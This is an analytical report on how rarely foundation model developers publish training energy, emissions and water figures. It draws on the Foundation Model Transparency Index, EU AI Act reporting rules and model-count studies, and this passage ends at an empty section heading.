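# How often foundation model developers disclose training energy use and emissions

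## What counts as disclosing training energy, carbon and water

A foundation model, such as GPT, Gemini or Llama, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), work through the training data for weeks or months and adjust the parameters a little at each step. The chips and the equipment that cools them use electricity throughout. Generating that electricity usually emits carbon dioxide, and cooling often consumes fresh water. Few developers publish the electricity use, carbon emissions or water consumption from training a particular model.

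People who forecast power demand want training energy figures because grid operators commit to new lines and power stations years ahead, and large training runs draw a lot of power in a few places. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that AI's computing needs may come to influence how countries allocate energy and water. With measured figures for a series of models, forecasters could work out how electricity use grows with computation instead of having to guess from chip counts and specifications.

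Two publications with similar names track what developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Transparency Index) has scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators since 2023. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile it, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The AI Index, a separate annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, follows broad statistical trends and does not score individual companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues drew this distinction in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), when they launched the scoring project.

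### From chip-hours to tonnes and litres

Developers rarely read training energy off a meter. Most published figures come from three multiplications:

- energy = GPU-hours × power per chip × PUE
- emissions = energy × carbon intensity
- water = energy × litres per kilowatt-hour

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computing equipment's electricity use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity.

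Suppose a developer runs 1,000 GPUs for 1,000 hours, or one million GPU-hours. (These numbers are invented.) If each GPU draws 0.5 kilowatts, together they use 500,000 kilowatt-hours, or 500 megawatt-hours (MWh). A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 600 MWh. At 0.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the run emits 240 tonnes. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, it consumes 1.2 million litres of water.

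Every factor involves some judgement. Developers often use the chip's rated maximum power instead of measuring its power use, which overstates the chip's own draw but leaves out the processors, memory and networking around it. Data centre operators usually quote water use per kilowatt-hour used by computing equipment, excluding overheads, so the water figure in the example should arguably be 1.0 million litres. That figure also covers only water used on site, not water used by power stations.

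Carbon intensity has the widest range of defensible values, because companies count emissions in two ways. Location-based emissions reflect the actual mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based emissions reflect the clean power the company has paid for, through supply contracts or tradable certificates. If the developer in the example buys certificates for 600 MWh of wind power, its market-based emissions fall to zero, but its location-based emissions are still 240 tonnes because the same grid supplied the building. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most large companies follow, calls for reporting both. Anyone comparing two models needs to know which method each developer used.

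### How a developer earns a point

The Transparency Index awards a company one point if its statement about its own model meets a written standard, and no points otherwise. It does not measure electricity use.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on a single flagship model. In 2023 the researchers chose the model themselves, based on prominence and capability. Since 2024 participating companies have chosen their own, under guidance that *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) summarises as a mix of resource expenditure, capability and societal impact. The researchers apply the single-model rule flexibly. The 2025 index lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, but IBM earned its energy point with a figure for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model in the same family.

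Two researchers score every indicator independently and discuss their disagreements. They initially agreed on about 85% of scores in 2023 and 2024 and on 89% in 2025. The company then sees its scores and can contest them. In 2023 the team searched the public record itself, gave companies two weeks to reply, and accepted only information that was public by 15 September. Eight of the ten companies contested scores, and gained 1.25 points on average. From 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen of the 19 companies approached did so in 2024, compared with seven of 23 in 2025, when the team compiled reports for six more companies with some help from an AI agent. In 2025 scores rose by an average of 9.7 points between the first and final scoring. Some of the points in the later editions therefore reflect disclosures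 that companies made because of the scoring process.

All-or-nothing scoring also separates direct from indirect disclosure. A developer discloses directly when it publishes its energy use or emissions, and indirectly when it publishes only figures, such as chip-hours or training computation, that let an outsider estimate them. The same distinction applies to training computation. In 2023 no developer earned the point for disclosing computation, although Bommasani and colleagues observed that several had released enough information to estimate it or set an upper bound.

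### The wording, before and after 2025

The team used the same indicators and thresholds in 2023 and 2024. For 2025 it rewrote the list, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The old and new environmental indicators compare as follows.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | "Is the amount of energy expended in building the model disclosed?" | Same question, retitled "Energy usage for final training run" |
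| Carbon | Whether the developer discloses the carbon emitted through that energy use | "Is the amount of carbon emitted in building the model disclosed?" |
| Other impacts | "Are any broader environmental impacts from building the model besides carbon emissions disclosed?" | "Is the amount of clean water used in building the model disclosed?" |

The last row changed most. Under the older wording, a developer could earn the point for broader impact with any meaningful discussion, even an incomplete one, and the scoring notes listed cooling water and the metals in chips as possible topics. Since 2025, a developer has had to give a number for water, and metals are no longer covered. The 2024 point for broader impact and the 2025 point for water therefore reward different disclosures.

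The energy indicator is ambiguous about how much of the development process it covers. Its 2025 title refers to the final training run, which produced the released model and excludes earlier experiments and failed runs, but the question below it still refers to "building the model". Under the scoring notes, a developer can use either scope as long as it makes clear which one. The 2025 edition has two indicators for computation, one for the final run and one that includes research and experiments. Energy, carbon and water have only one each, so a developer can earn all three points without including its experiments.

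Every edition has required only one significant figure. A reported 500 MWh can therefore mean anything from 450 to 550 MWh, which is tolerable, but a reported 1 × 10^4 MWh can mean anything from 9,500 to 15,000 MWh.

An estimate also counts as disclosure, but since 2025 the developer has had to describe how it made the estimate. The team provides a sample answer for an imaginary developer, which appears alongside the real answers in reports such as IBM's. The imaginary developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit of training computation) and converts this to energy at 3.74 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh. The result is about 13,400 MWh, which the sample answer rounds to 1 × 10^4. The next answer gives emissions of 5,000 tonnes, using 0.375 tonnes per MWh. Calculating emissions from the rounded energy figure gives 3,750 tonnes, a quarter less.

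The conversion factor is a bigger worry than the rounding. It corresponds to an Nvidia A100 chip running at its advertised peak speed, which real training runs do not reach. IBM's disclosed figures, for a newer chip, work out to about a fifth as many operations per megawatt-hour. A developer that copied the model answer's method could earn the point with an energy figure several times too low, but an outsider could catch the error because the developer would have shown its working.

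The most consequential change concerns missing data. A developer that trains on rented machines may depend on its cloud provider for energy or water figures. Under the 2025 notes for all three indicators, a developer that cannot measure or estimate the quantity for this reason still earns the point if it states what information it lacks and why. Wan and colleagues add that a contract forbidding disclosure will generally do as well, if the developer is clear about the obligation. The 2023 notes on energy and carbon contain no such provision, and the 2024 edition kept the 2023 standard, so the rule is new. (The nearest thing in 2023 was a general allowance for companies that said they did not carry out a practice at all, such as collecting user feedback.)

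There is a reasonable case for the rule, because it avoids penalising a company for data it does not hold and identifies who does hold them. But this situation should be rare for energy. A cloud customer normally knows how many GPU-hours it paid for, chip makers publish rated power, and a typical PUE is easy to look up, which is enough for a one-figure estimate. In any case, the number of developers with the 2025 energy point is only an upper limit on the number that published an energy figure.

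### Reporting to a regulator

A company can also account for its energy use to an authority without telling the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly what this report calls foundation models) must keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets out the details.

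The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has a line for training energy but none for carbon or water. The energy figure must be in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, which is stricter than the Transparency Index. The model provider must also describe how it measured or estimated the amount, since the form leaves the method open unless the Commission sets one in a further legal act. If the model provider cannot estimate the energy because a compute or hardware provider has withheld critical information, it may enter "N/A" and should then disclose what type of information it lacks.

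Only the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and national authorities, which must go through the AI Office, can ask to see the energy entry. Companies that build products on the model do not receive it. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep trade secrets confidential. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" making any of the documentation public. These documentation measures do not apply to qualifying open-source models unless the model falls in the Act's category of systemic risk. A provider can therefore fully meet its EU duty and still earn no energy point from the Transparency Index.

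The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

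In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about the "N/A" option to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. He argued that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Act's technical annex gives his argument some support, because it lets a provider that does not know the energy consumption base the figure on the computational resources used, and it does not mention leaving the entry blank.

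The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to answer the complaint about energy reporting and to clarify its position that it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code by an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. In October 2026 she closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her office can press the Commission but cannot order it to change the Code.

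## What the Transparency Index found from 2023 to 2025

In the December 2025 edition of the Transparency Index, the latest as of early December 2026, two of 13 developers earned the point for training energy, three for carbon and two for water. Ten developers earned none of these points.

| 2025 indicator | Disclosure rate | Developers with the point |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 of 13 (15%) | IBM, Writer |
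| Carbon | 3 of 13 (23%) | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Water | 2 of 13 (15%) | IBM, Writer |

Writer sells language models to businesses. The ten developers with no points are AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

### Checking the 2025 count

Wan and colleagues make a few slips in their paper (they once refer to 14 companies and give two different totals for Anthropic), so the counts are worth checking. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index, publishes a scored report on each company. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows zeros for energy, carbon and water. In the equivalent reports, IBM and Writer get all three points, and Meta gets only the carbon point.

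The three environmental indicators belong to a group of nine on computing resources. Wan and colleagues publish each company's score for the group, which is enough to show that most of the remaining companies earned no environmental points. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero. Alibaba, Amazon and xAI scored one each, for naming who supplied their computing power. DeepSeek scored four, for disclosing its supplier, its hardware, the length of its training run and how it divides computing between teams. AI21 Labs earned one point besides the one for naming its suppliers, but Wan and colleagues list it among the ten companies with no environmental disclosure.

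Both energy points reflect published numbers: neither IBM nor Writer relied on the allowance for missing data.

Meta nearly became the third developer to earn the energy point. It published its GPU-hours and the power of each GPU in the same table, and multiplying the two gives the chips' energy use. The scorers refused the point because Meta stated only power, in watts, according to Stanford CRFM's report on the company. DeepSeek's points for hardware and training time imply that it also published its chip-hours, so an outsider could roughly estimate energy use for four of the 13 developers.

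Those four are not a representative sample of training runs. Wan and colleagues report that developers disclose least about the models that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates used the most computation. These estimates are uncertain because the developers publish so little, but the hardware disclosures are consistent with this pattern. IBM trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 GPUs, and Writer trained its flagship, Palmyra X5, on 512. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips across more than one data centre. Even two such groups contain 23 times as many chips as IBM used. The two published energy figures therefore probably cover much less than 15% of the electricity that the 13 developers used to train their flagships.

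Developers that release a model's weights (its trained parameters) do not always disclose its training energy use. Of the five developers with open-weight flagships, only IBM earned the energy point, and only IBM and Meta earned the carbon point. Writer, which keeps its weights private, earned both points.

### Why the three editions are hard to compare

The average total score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. These totals don't show whether energy disclosure followed the same path, because they cover 100 subjects, and the method, companies and models all changed between years.

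The rise in 2024 came partly from the switch to company-written reports. In 2023 the researchers found all ten companies opaque about the computational resources used to build their models. In 2024 each of the 14 participants published new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) mentions at least four companies that gave new information about computation, energy and synthetic data.

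If that count applies to each subject separately, at least four of 14 companies (29%) published something new about energy in 2024. This is a loose measure because new information does not always meet the standard for a point, and the count leaves out any company that had already published its energy use. The summary gives no separate rate for the energy or carbon point.

In 2025, every point for energy, carbon and water went to one of the seven companies that wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers could not find figures that the companies had never published. Wan and colleagues found that 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other inputs earned points only in company-written reports. They also suspect that companies unwilling to write a report are less open in general. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released weights or terms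 of use, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

Every company wrote its own report in 2024, so the fairer comparison is with the seven that did so in 2025. Two of those seven (29%) earned the energy point, which matches the 2024 figure. The match is partly luck, because the 2024 figure is only a rough minimum, but it suggests that lower participation could account for much of any fall in energy disclosure between the two editions. The public would still lose information, because companies that stop writing reports also stop publishing new figures in them.

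The companies assessed also changed. In 2023, Hugging Face and Stability AI were among the highest scorers, often because developers of open models disclosed more about inputs such as computing. Neither is in the 2025 edition, which added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. None of these four earned an environmental point. Without them, the 2025 rates would be two of nine for energy and three of nine for carbon.

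Most companies also presented a different flagship model. In 2024 Mistral's was the open-weight Mistral 7B, but in 2025 the researchers scored the closed Mistral Medium 3, and Mistral's score on inputs fell from 15 points to zero. The company had published environmental figures for Mistral Large 2 in July 2025, but these earned no points because the index scores only one model per company. A company can therefore publish training emissions for one model and still count as a non-discloser.

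The changes in wording matter less for energy and carbon, because the basic questions stayed nearly the same. Water disclosure has no usable trend, because only the 2025 edition requires developers to give an amount. AI21 Labs acknowledged in 2025 that cooling uses water but gave no amount. The 2025 rate of two in 13 is best treated as the first measurement in a new series.

### The six developers scored every time

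Six developers appear in all three editions, so following them avoids distortion from changes in which companies were scored. The table compares their total scores with their environmental points in 2025.

| Developer | Total 2023 | Total 2024 | Total 2025 | Energy point 2025 | Carbon point 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | No | No |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | No | No |
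| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | No | No |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | No | No |

The six companies assessed in all three years averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Their average fell 11 points from 2024 to 2025, while the overall average fell 17, so the change in which companies were assessed explains part of the overall decline.

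A company's total score is a poor predictor of whether it discloses training energy or emissions. Meta had the lowest total of the six companies in 2025 but was the only one to earn the point for carbon emissions. AI21 Labs had more than twice Meta's total but earned neither the energy point nor the carbon point.

None of the six developers earned the energy point in 2025, though at least one, AI21 Labs, had published an energy figure in 2024. Meta published a carbon estimate for Llama 2, its flagship in the first two editions, and another for Llama 4 in 2025. AI21 Labs published a carbon estimate only in 2024. The number of these developers with a carbon figure therefore fell from at least two in 2024 to one in 2025.

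With only six companies, one company's decision whether to disclose changes the rate by 17 percentage points. AI21 Labs accounts for the known decline in disclosure of both energy use and carbon emissions.

### How AI21 Labs stopped publishing its figures

AI21 Labs is an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses. For the 2024 index, it reported that training its flagship model, Jurassic-2, took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, used 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted, as Wan and colleagues quote it, "2 – 300 tCO2eq".

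AI21 Labs' energy figure is plausible. It implies 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, slightly above the ratio in IBM's disclosure. The carbon range of 2 to 300 tonnes is odd, because its upper end is 150 times its lower end, while the energy range varies by only a third. Emissions of 2 tonnes would require almost carbon-free electricity. AI21 Labs most likely meant "two to three hundred" tonnes, since its energy range gives 222 to 296 tonnes at 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the US average that IBM and Writer both used. If so, taking the 2-tonne figure literally would understate the emissions about a hundredfold.

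In 2025 the company presented a new flagship model, Jamba 1.6, and gave no figures for computation, energy or carbon. It wrote that it was aware of potential additional environmental impacts, such as water use for cooling, and that its computing providers had "active sustainability and carbon offset programs", and it linked to pages from Google and Amazon. An offset programme affects how a company accounts for its emissions, but does not show how much electricity a training run used.

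Dependence on cloud providers does not explain the change very well. AI21 Labs used both Nvidia chips and Google's TPU chips for Jurassic-2 and was able to produce an estimate. It still knew its hardware in 2025, when it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. If its providers had withheld essential information, it could have earned the point under the new rule by naming what was missing.

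AI21 Labs did cooperate with the researchers. It wrote its own report, and its total rose by 19 points, the largest gain of any company, while it discussed its scores with them. But it also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 2024. This suggests that it had become more guarded about how it builds its models in general, not just about energy. The earlier figures are still public, but they may not apply to Jamba.

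### The reasons developers give

Many developers give no reason for not disclosing information. Meta left the water question blank. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, describing the information as "proprietary" and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Some companies declined to take part in the index. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

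Google gave the fullest explanation, with different reasons for different subjects. It cited trade secrets and security for training computation. In Stanford CRFM's report on the company, Google argued that competitors could work out its approach by combining the number of operations with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. It also warned that attackers could use the same information to reverse-engineer the model.

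Google said that "precise and consistent measurements" of energy and carbon across diverse AI systems were not yet technically feasible and that no standard methodology existed, especially for public rankings. It also cited the lack of a standard for water, and gave a company-wide total instead, about 24 billion litres in 2023. That total covers offices and every data centre service, so readers cannot work out one model's water use from it.

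Google has a point about comparisons. Because developers choose their own assumptions and scope, a ranking could penalise the company that counted most thoroughly.

But a rough estimate with an explanation of the method is enough to earn the point, and the index does not rank companies by energy use. IBM and Writer also had no standard to follow, and they made estimates from GPU-hours. Google is better placed than Writer to make an estimate, because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Writer rents its computing power and could not find out from its providers whether they used cleaner electricity.

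Google has also published such figures before, without relying on an industry standard. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated the energy use and emissions of several of the company's models in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They put T5, a language model, at 86 MWh and 47 tonnes. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, then its largest language model, gave training emissions of about 271 tonnes. For Gemma, a family of small open-weight models released in 2024, the company estimated about 131 tonnes for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training.

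Google's commitments in Europe are also in tension with its answer. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose documentation form includes training energy, and because Google owns its hardware, it can hardly claim that a computing supplier withheld the data. Signing therefore implies that Google expects to be able to produce a number, even if only regulators see it.

The better explanation may be that Google wants to keep its training computation secret, although it does not give this as a reason for withholding energy figures. Someone who knows a training run's energy use and the type of chip can estimate the number of operations, probably to within a factor of two or three. Google has said that it trained Gemini 2.5 on its TPU v5p chips, so an energy figure would reveal roughly how much computation it used. It had already published the parameter counts of the models for which it disclosed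 emissions, which fits this explanation, but it has not published the size of Gemini 2.5.

If this is right, a standard method for measuring energy would make the published figures easier to compare but would not persuade the largest developers to publish more of them. Wan and colleagues attribute the gaps between companies mainly to how much each prioritizes transparency, since IBM earned every point for inputs while others earned none. But IBM had less to lose by disclosing, because it trained a small model, released the weights and described the architecture in full. Its energy figure therefore revealed little that a competitor could not already work out. OpenAI or Google would reveal more with the same disclosure, and IBM's example cannot show how much that would harm them.

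## What studies that count across many models found

The Transparency Index scores one model per company, so Mistral got no credit for publishing figures on an older model. Studies that count models can include such cases. They can also cover earlier years, because papers and announcements from before 2023 are still available.

### Notable models since 2010

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) sorted 754 models released between 2010 and March 2025 into direct disclosure, indirect disclosure and no disclosure. They took the models from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which covers those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance. They based the classification on the dataset and each model's own paper, documentation or announcement. They counted measurements or estimates as direct disclosure, and training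 computation or released weights as indirect disclosure.

No models from 2010 to 2018 had direct disclosure, and 17% had indirect disclosure (0% to 33% in any one year). Luccioni and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since models of that period needed far less computation. Disclosure improved from 2019 to 2022, as awareness of the environmental costs grew and more developers released weights. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and dropped sharply afterward. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models had no disclosure. The researchers link the reversal to the spread of commercial, proprietary models after 2022, which the launch of ChatGPT may have spurred.

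Even the peak represents very few models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same Epoch AI dataset, shows about 90 notable models for 2022, so roughly nine had direct disclosure. The data for the first quarter of 2025 probably cover only about two dozen models. Luccioni and colleagues accessed the data on 6 April, less than a week after the quarter ended. Developers sometimes publish technical details well after a release, so a later count might find somewhat more disclosure for that quarter.

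The share of models with disclosed figures can fall even if no developer changes its policy. A count of models gives more weight to companies that release many, so the share falls if companies that disclose nothing release more. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while Meta, which regularly publishes training emissions, produced three. AI21 Labs did stop publishing its figures, but the model count cannot show how common such cases are.

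The categories are also looser than the Transparency Index's indicators. Direct disclosure requires only one figure, either energy or emissions. In a sample of 11 models for which Luccioni and colleagues list training figures, three have an emissions figure but no energy figure. Indirect disclosure is looser still, because releasing the weights is enough. Outsiders can use the weights to determine a model's size and measure the electricity it uses when run, but not to determine how long training lasted or how much data it used. For some models in this category, they therefore have little basis for estimating training energy.

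### Weighting models by use

People hardly use most of those 754 models today, so Luccioni and colleagues also looked at which models were in use in May 2025, using traffic figures published by OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies. Of its 20 most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, and three more (DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo) had indirect disclosure. 84% of tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure.

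These percentages cover one month of traffic on OpenRouter. They exclude conversations in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps and requests that businesses send straight to a model's developer. Most of that traffic went to models without disclosure, so including it would probably raise the 84%. The percentages also exclude use of models that people download and run on their own machines. Because these models have open weights, they count as having at least indirect disclosure, and including them would lower the 84%. The app and direct business traffic is probably much larger than this local use, but nobody publishes the totals needed to check.

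The usage figures are also out of date. Google and Mistral have since published environmental figures per prompt, although *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they withheld their total usage and did not describe the prompts they treated as representative. These figures expose a weakness in the coding rule that Luccioni and colleagues used, because any energy or emissions figure can count as direct disclosure, including one for answering prompts. If someone repeated the count today and credited Google's models for the per-prompt figures, direct disclosure could rise substantially without any new training figures.

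### Uploads to Hugging Face

By far the lowest disclosure rate comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, which hosts more than two million of them. In 2022 the site added a field where uploaders can record a model's carbon emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.2% of repositories, each the page and files for one uploaded model, use it.

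This rate is a poor measure of how often major developers disclose, partly because many repositories involve no new training to report. Wang and colleagues note that many are re-uploads, conversions to another file format or compressed copies of existing models. About 1.7 million of the models are publicly accessible. When the researchers kept only widely used ones, with more than 5,000 downloads each, 5,227 remained.

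The largest commercial models are also missing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not upload the weights of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini. If all 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index filled in the field for their flagship models, the rate across two million repositories would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points.

The field also misses emissions that a developer reports only in the text of its documentation. Wang and colleagues connect the field with CodeCarbon, a tool that logs the hardware's power use and the grid's carbon intensity during training. Someone who did not run such a tool during training cannot recover the same measurements later but could still make a rough estimate from chip-hours.

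Disclosure is better but uneven among the 5,227 popular models. Wang and colleagues sort them into models with enough information to cross-check an estimate, models with only part of that information, and models with little or none. They use the first group to fill gaps in the second, and use general assumptions for the third. Because they want to estimate total emissions, they sort models by how usable the information is, so a model can be in the first group even if its developer hasn't published an emissions figure.

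### Original and repeated findings in the AI Index

Each of the last three editions of the AI Index discusses transparency, but only part of what they report is new evidence, so the Index is not a fully separate source of disclosure rates.

For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the team reviewed the technical reports of prominent foundation models and concluded that most developers did not disclose carbon emissions. It listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral as companies that did not report training emissions, and Meta as one that did. The team based its conclusion on its own review, and cited the Transparency Index as a study with consistent findings. It gave no count of developers or reports, so readers cannot calculate a disclosure rate.

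The statement about Google is too broad, because the company had published training emissions for PaLM and Gemma, though not for Gemini.

The 2024 edition described a recent shift toward openness about training emissions, which seems to contradict the decline that Luccioni and colleagues found after 2022. Its evidence includes a chart of emissions for 12 models. Outside researchers produced the figures for the four models from 2020 to 2022, while developers provided the figures for all eight from 2023. But those eight came from only four developers, because four are different sizes of Llama 2 and two are versions of Luminous, a German model. The chart also leaves out models for which nobody had a figure. It shows that some developers were publishing emissions in 2023, but the share of all notable models with published emissions could still have been falling.

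Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) cites the 2024 Transparency Index for its finding that transparency had improved. It also lists training emissions for models including GPT-4, but OpenAI did not publish that number, so an emissions figure in the AI Index does not necessarily mean that the developer disclosed one.

Stanford HAI repeats the Transparency Index's average scores in its 2026 edition, so citing both publications for the 2025 decline counts one finding twice.

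In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data to report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need these details to estimate energy use. They can approximate the number of operations from parameters and dataset size, and calculate chip-hours from duration and the number of chips. Power draw during training is also unavailable for many of the newest models because their developers disclose so little. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, although code alone would not reveal how much electricity a run used.

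These findings and the count by Luccioni and colleagues examine different disclosures but use the same dataset, so any bias in which models Epoch AI considers notable affects both.

### What a customer could find out in 2026

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from August 2026, includes a more recent review of what companies publish. The paper proposes a way for businesses to account for emissions from the AI services they buy, so its review focuses on information a customer could use. The review covers four companies. The paper does not calculate its own disclosure rate and cites the Transparency Index for the overall size of the disclosure gap.

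The review rates Meta as the most open developer on training emissions, because Meta publishes GPU-hours, chip type and both location-based and market-based emissions for each Llama release. Google is the most open about the energy and emissions of running its models, and publishes figures for a typical Gemini text prompt. Google Cloud also shows customers their emissions by project, region and service, but these figures exclude training. Amazon's cloud business launched a similar tool in April 2026, and Microsoft has a dashboard for its cloud customers. Neither company reports the emissions of its AI model service separately.

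Disclosures are easy to misinterpret, and the white paper appears to have paired the emissions of several models with the GPU-hours of one. It lists 11,390 tonnes of emissions and 7.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.3, but Luccioni and colleagues give 11,390 tonnes as the total for the Llama 3 family. At 700 watts per GPU, 7.0 million GPU-hours would use 4,900 MWh, so the white paper's figures imply emissions of 2.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the level of a typical coal plant.

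It also recommends that developers publish training emissions divided by the number of tokens a model will process over its lifetime. Developers could then keep both the total and the number of tokens secret, which might suit a company like Google that wants to hide its training computation. A customer could use this figure to calculate its share of the emissions, but it would not help someone forecasting power demand, who needs the total energy.

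### Why the rates differ

The studies produce rates from under 0.2% to 23% largely because they count different things.

| Unit | Study | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Wan and colleagues | 2 of 13 earned the energy point and 3 of 13 the carbon point in 2025 | Comparing major developers' current practice |
| Notable model | Luccioni and colleagues | Direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022 | Following change over many years |
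| Repository | Wang and colleagues | Under 0.2% use the emissions field | Seeing whether people who share models record emissions |
| Token of use | Luccioni and colleagues | 2% direct, 14% indirect and 84% none in May 2025 | Judging how much use involves models with published information |

Of these counts, the company count best measures how often major developers disclose training energy, because it has a separate energy indicator and no company can dominate it by releasing many models. The model count is better for tracking the long-term trend. Neither measures what share of training electricity the published figures cover, because that would require weighting each model by its energy use, which most developers withhold.

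The studies show more clearly that disclosure is rare than whether it is rising or falling. Luccioni and colleagues have the only long series, which shows disclosure rising until 2022 and then falling. The Transparency Index started after that peak and covers a small, changing group of companies, so it cannot establish how energy disclosure has changed since. Research that Stanford HAI cited in 2024 suggests that emissions reporting was declining on Hugging Face. But uploads there have tripled since 2023, and large numbers of copies and conversions could lower the reporting rate even if more people reported emissions every year. The evidence for a decline is stronger for indirect disclosure by the largest developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold basic facts about training that would let outsiders estimate energy use and emissions.

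## What the published figures contain and what outsiders must estimate

Only IBM, Writer and Meta earned the 2025 carbon point, and all three appear to have calculated their figures from GPU-hours instead of metering the electricity. The table combines the disclosures in IBM's report and in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* and *Meta Transparency Report*. A dagger (†) marks a calculation from the disclosed numbers that the company did not publish.

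| | IBM Granite 3.0 8B | Writer Palmyra X5 | Meta Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 832,102 | 340,000 | 7.38 million |
| Power per GPU, with any overhead | 0.7 kW × 1.3 = 0.91 kW | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Energy | 757 MWh | about 140 MWh | about 5,200 MWh† |
| Carbon | 295 tonnes | 55 tonnes | 1,999 tonnes location-based, 0 market-based |
| Water | 2.1 million litres | 0.03 million litres | Not disclosed |
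| Training computation | 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP† |
| Energy per 10^24 FLOP | about 1,340 MWh† | about 117 MWh† | about 820 MWh† |

The computation figure for Llama 4 uses the same rule of thumb as Writer's: six operations for each token of training data and each parameter active on that token. (Both companies' models use only some of their parameters at a time.)

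### Why IBM's and Writer's figures differ elevenfold

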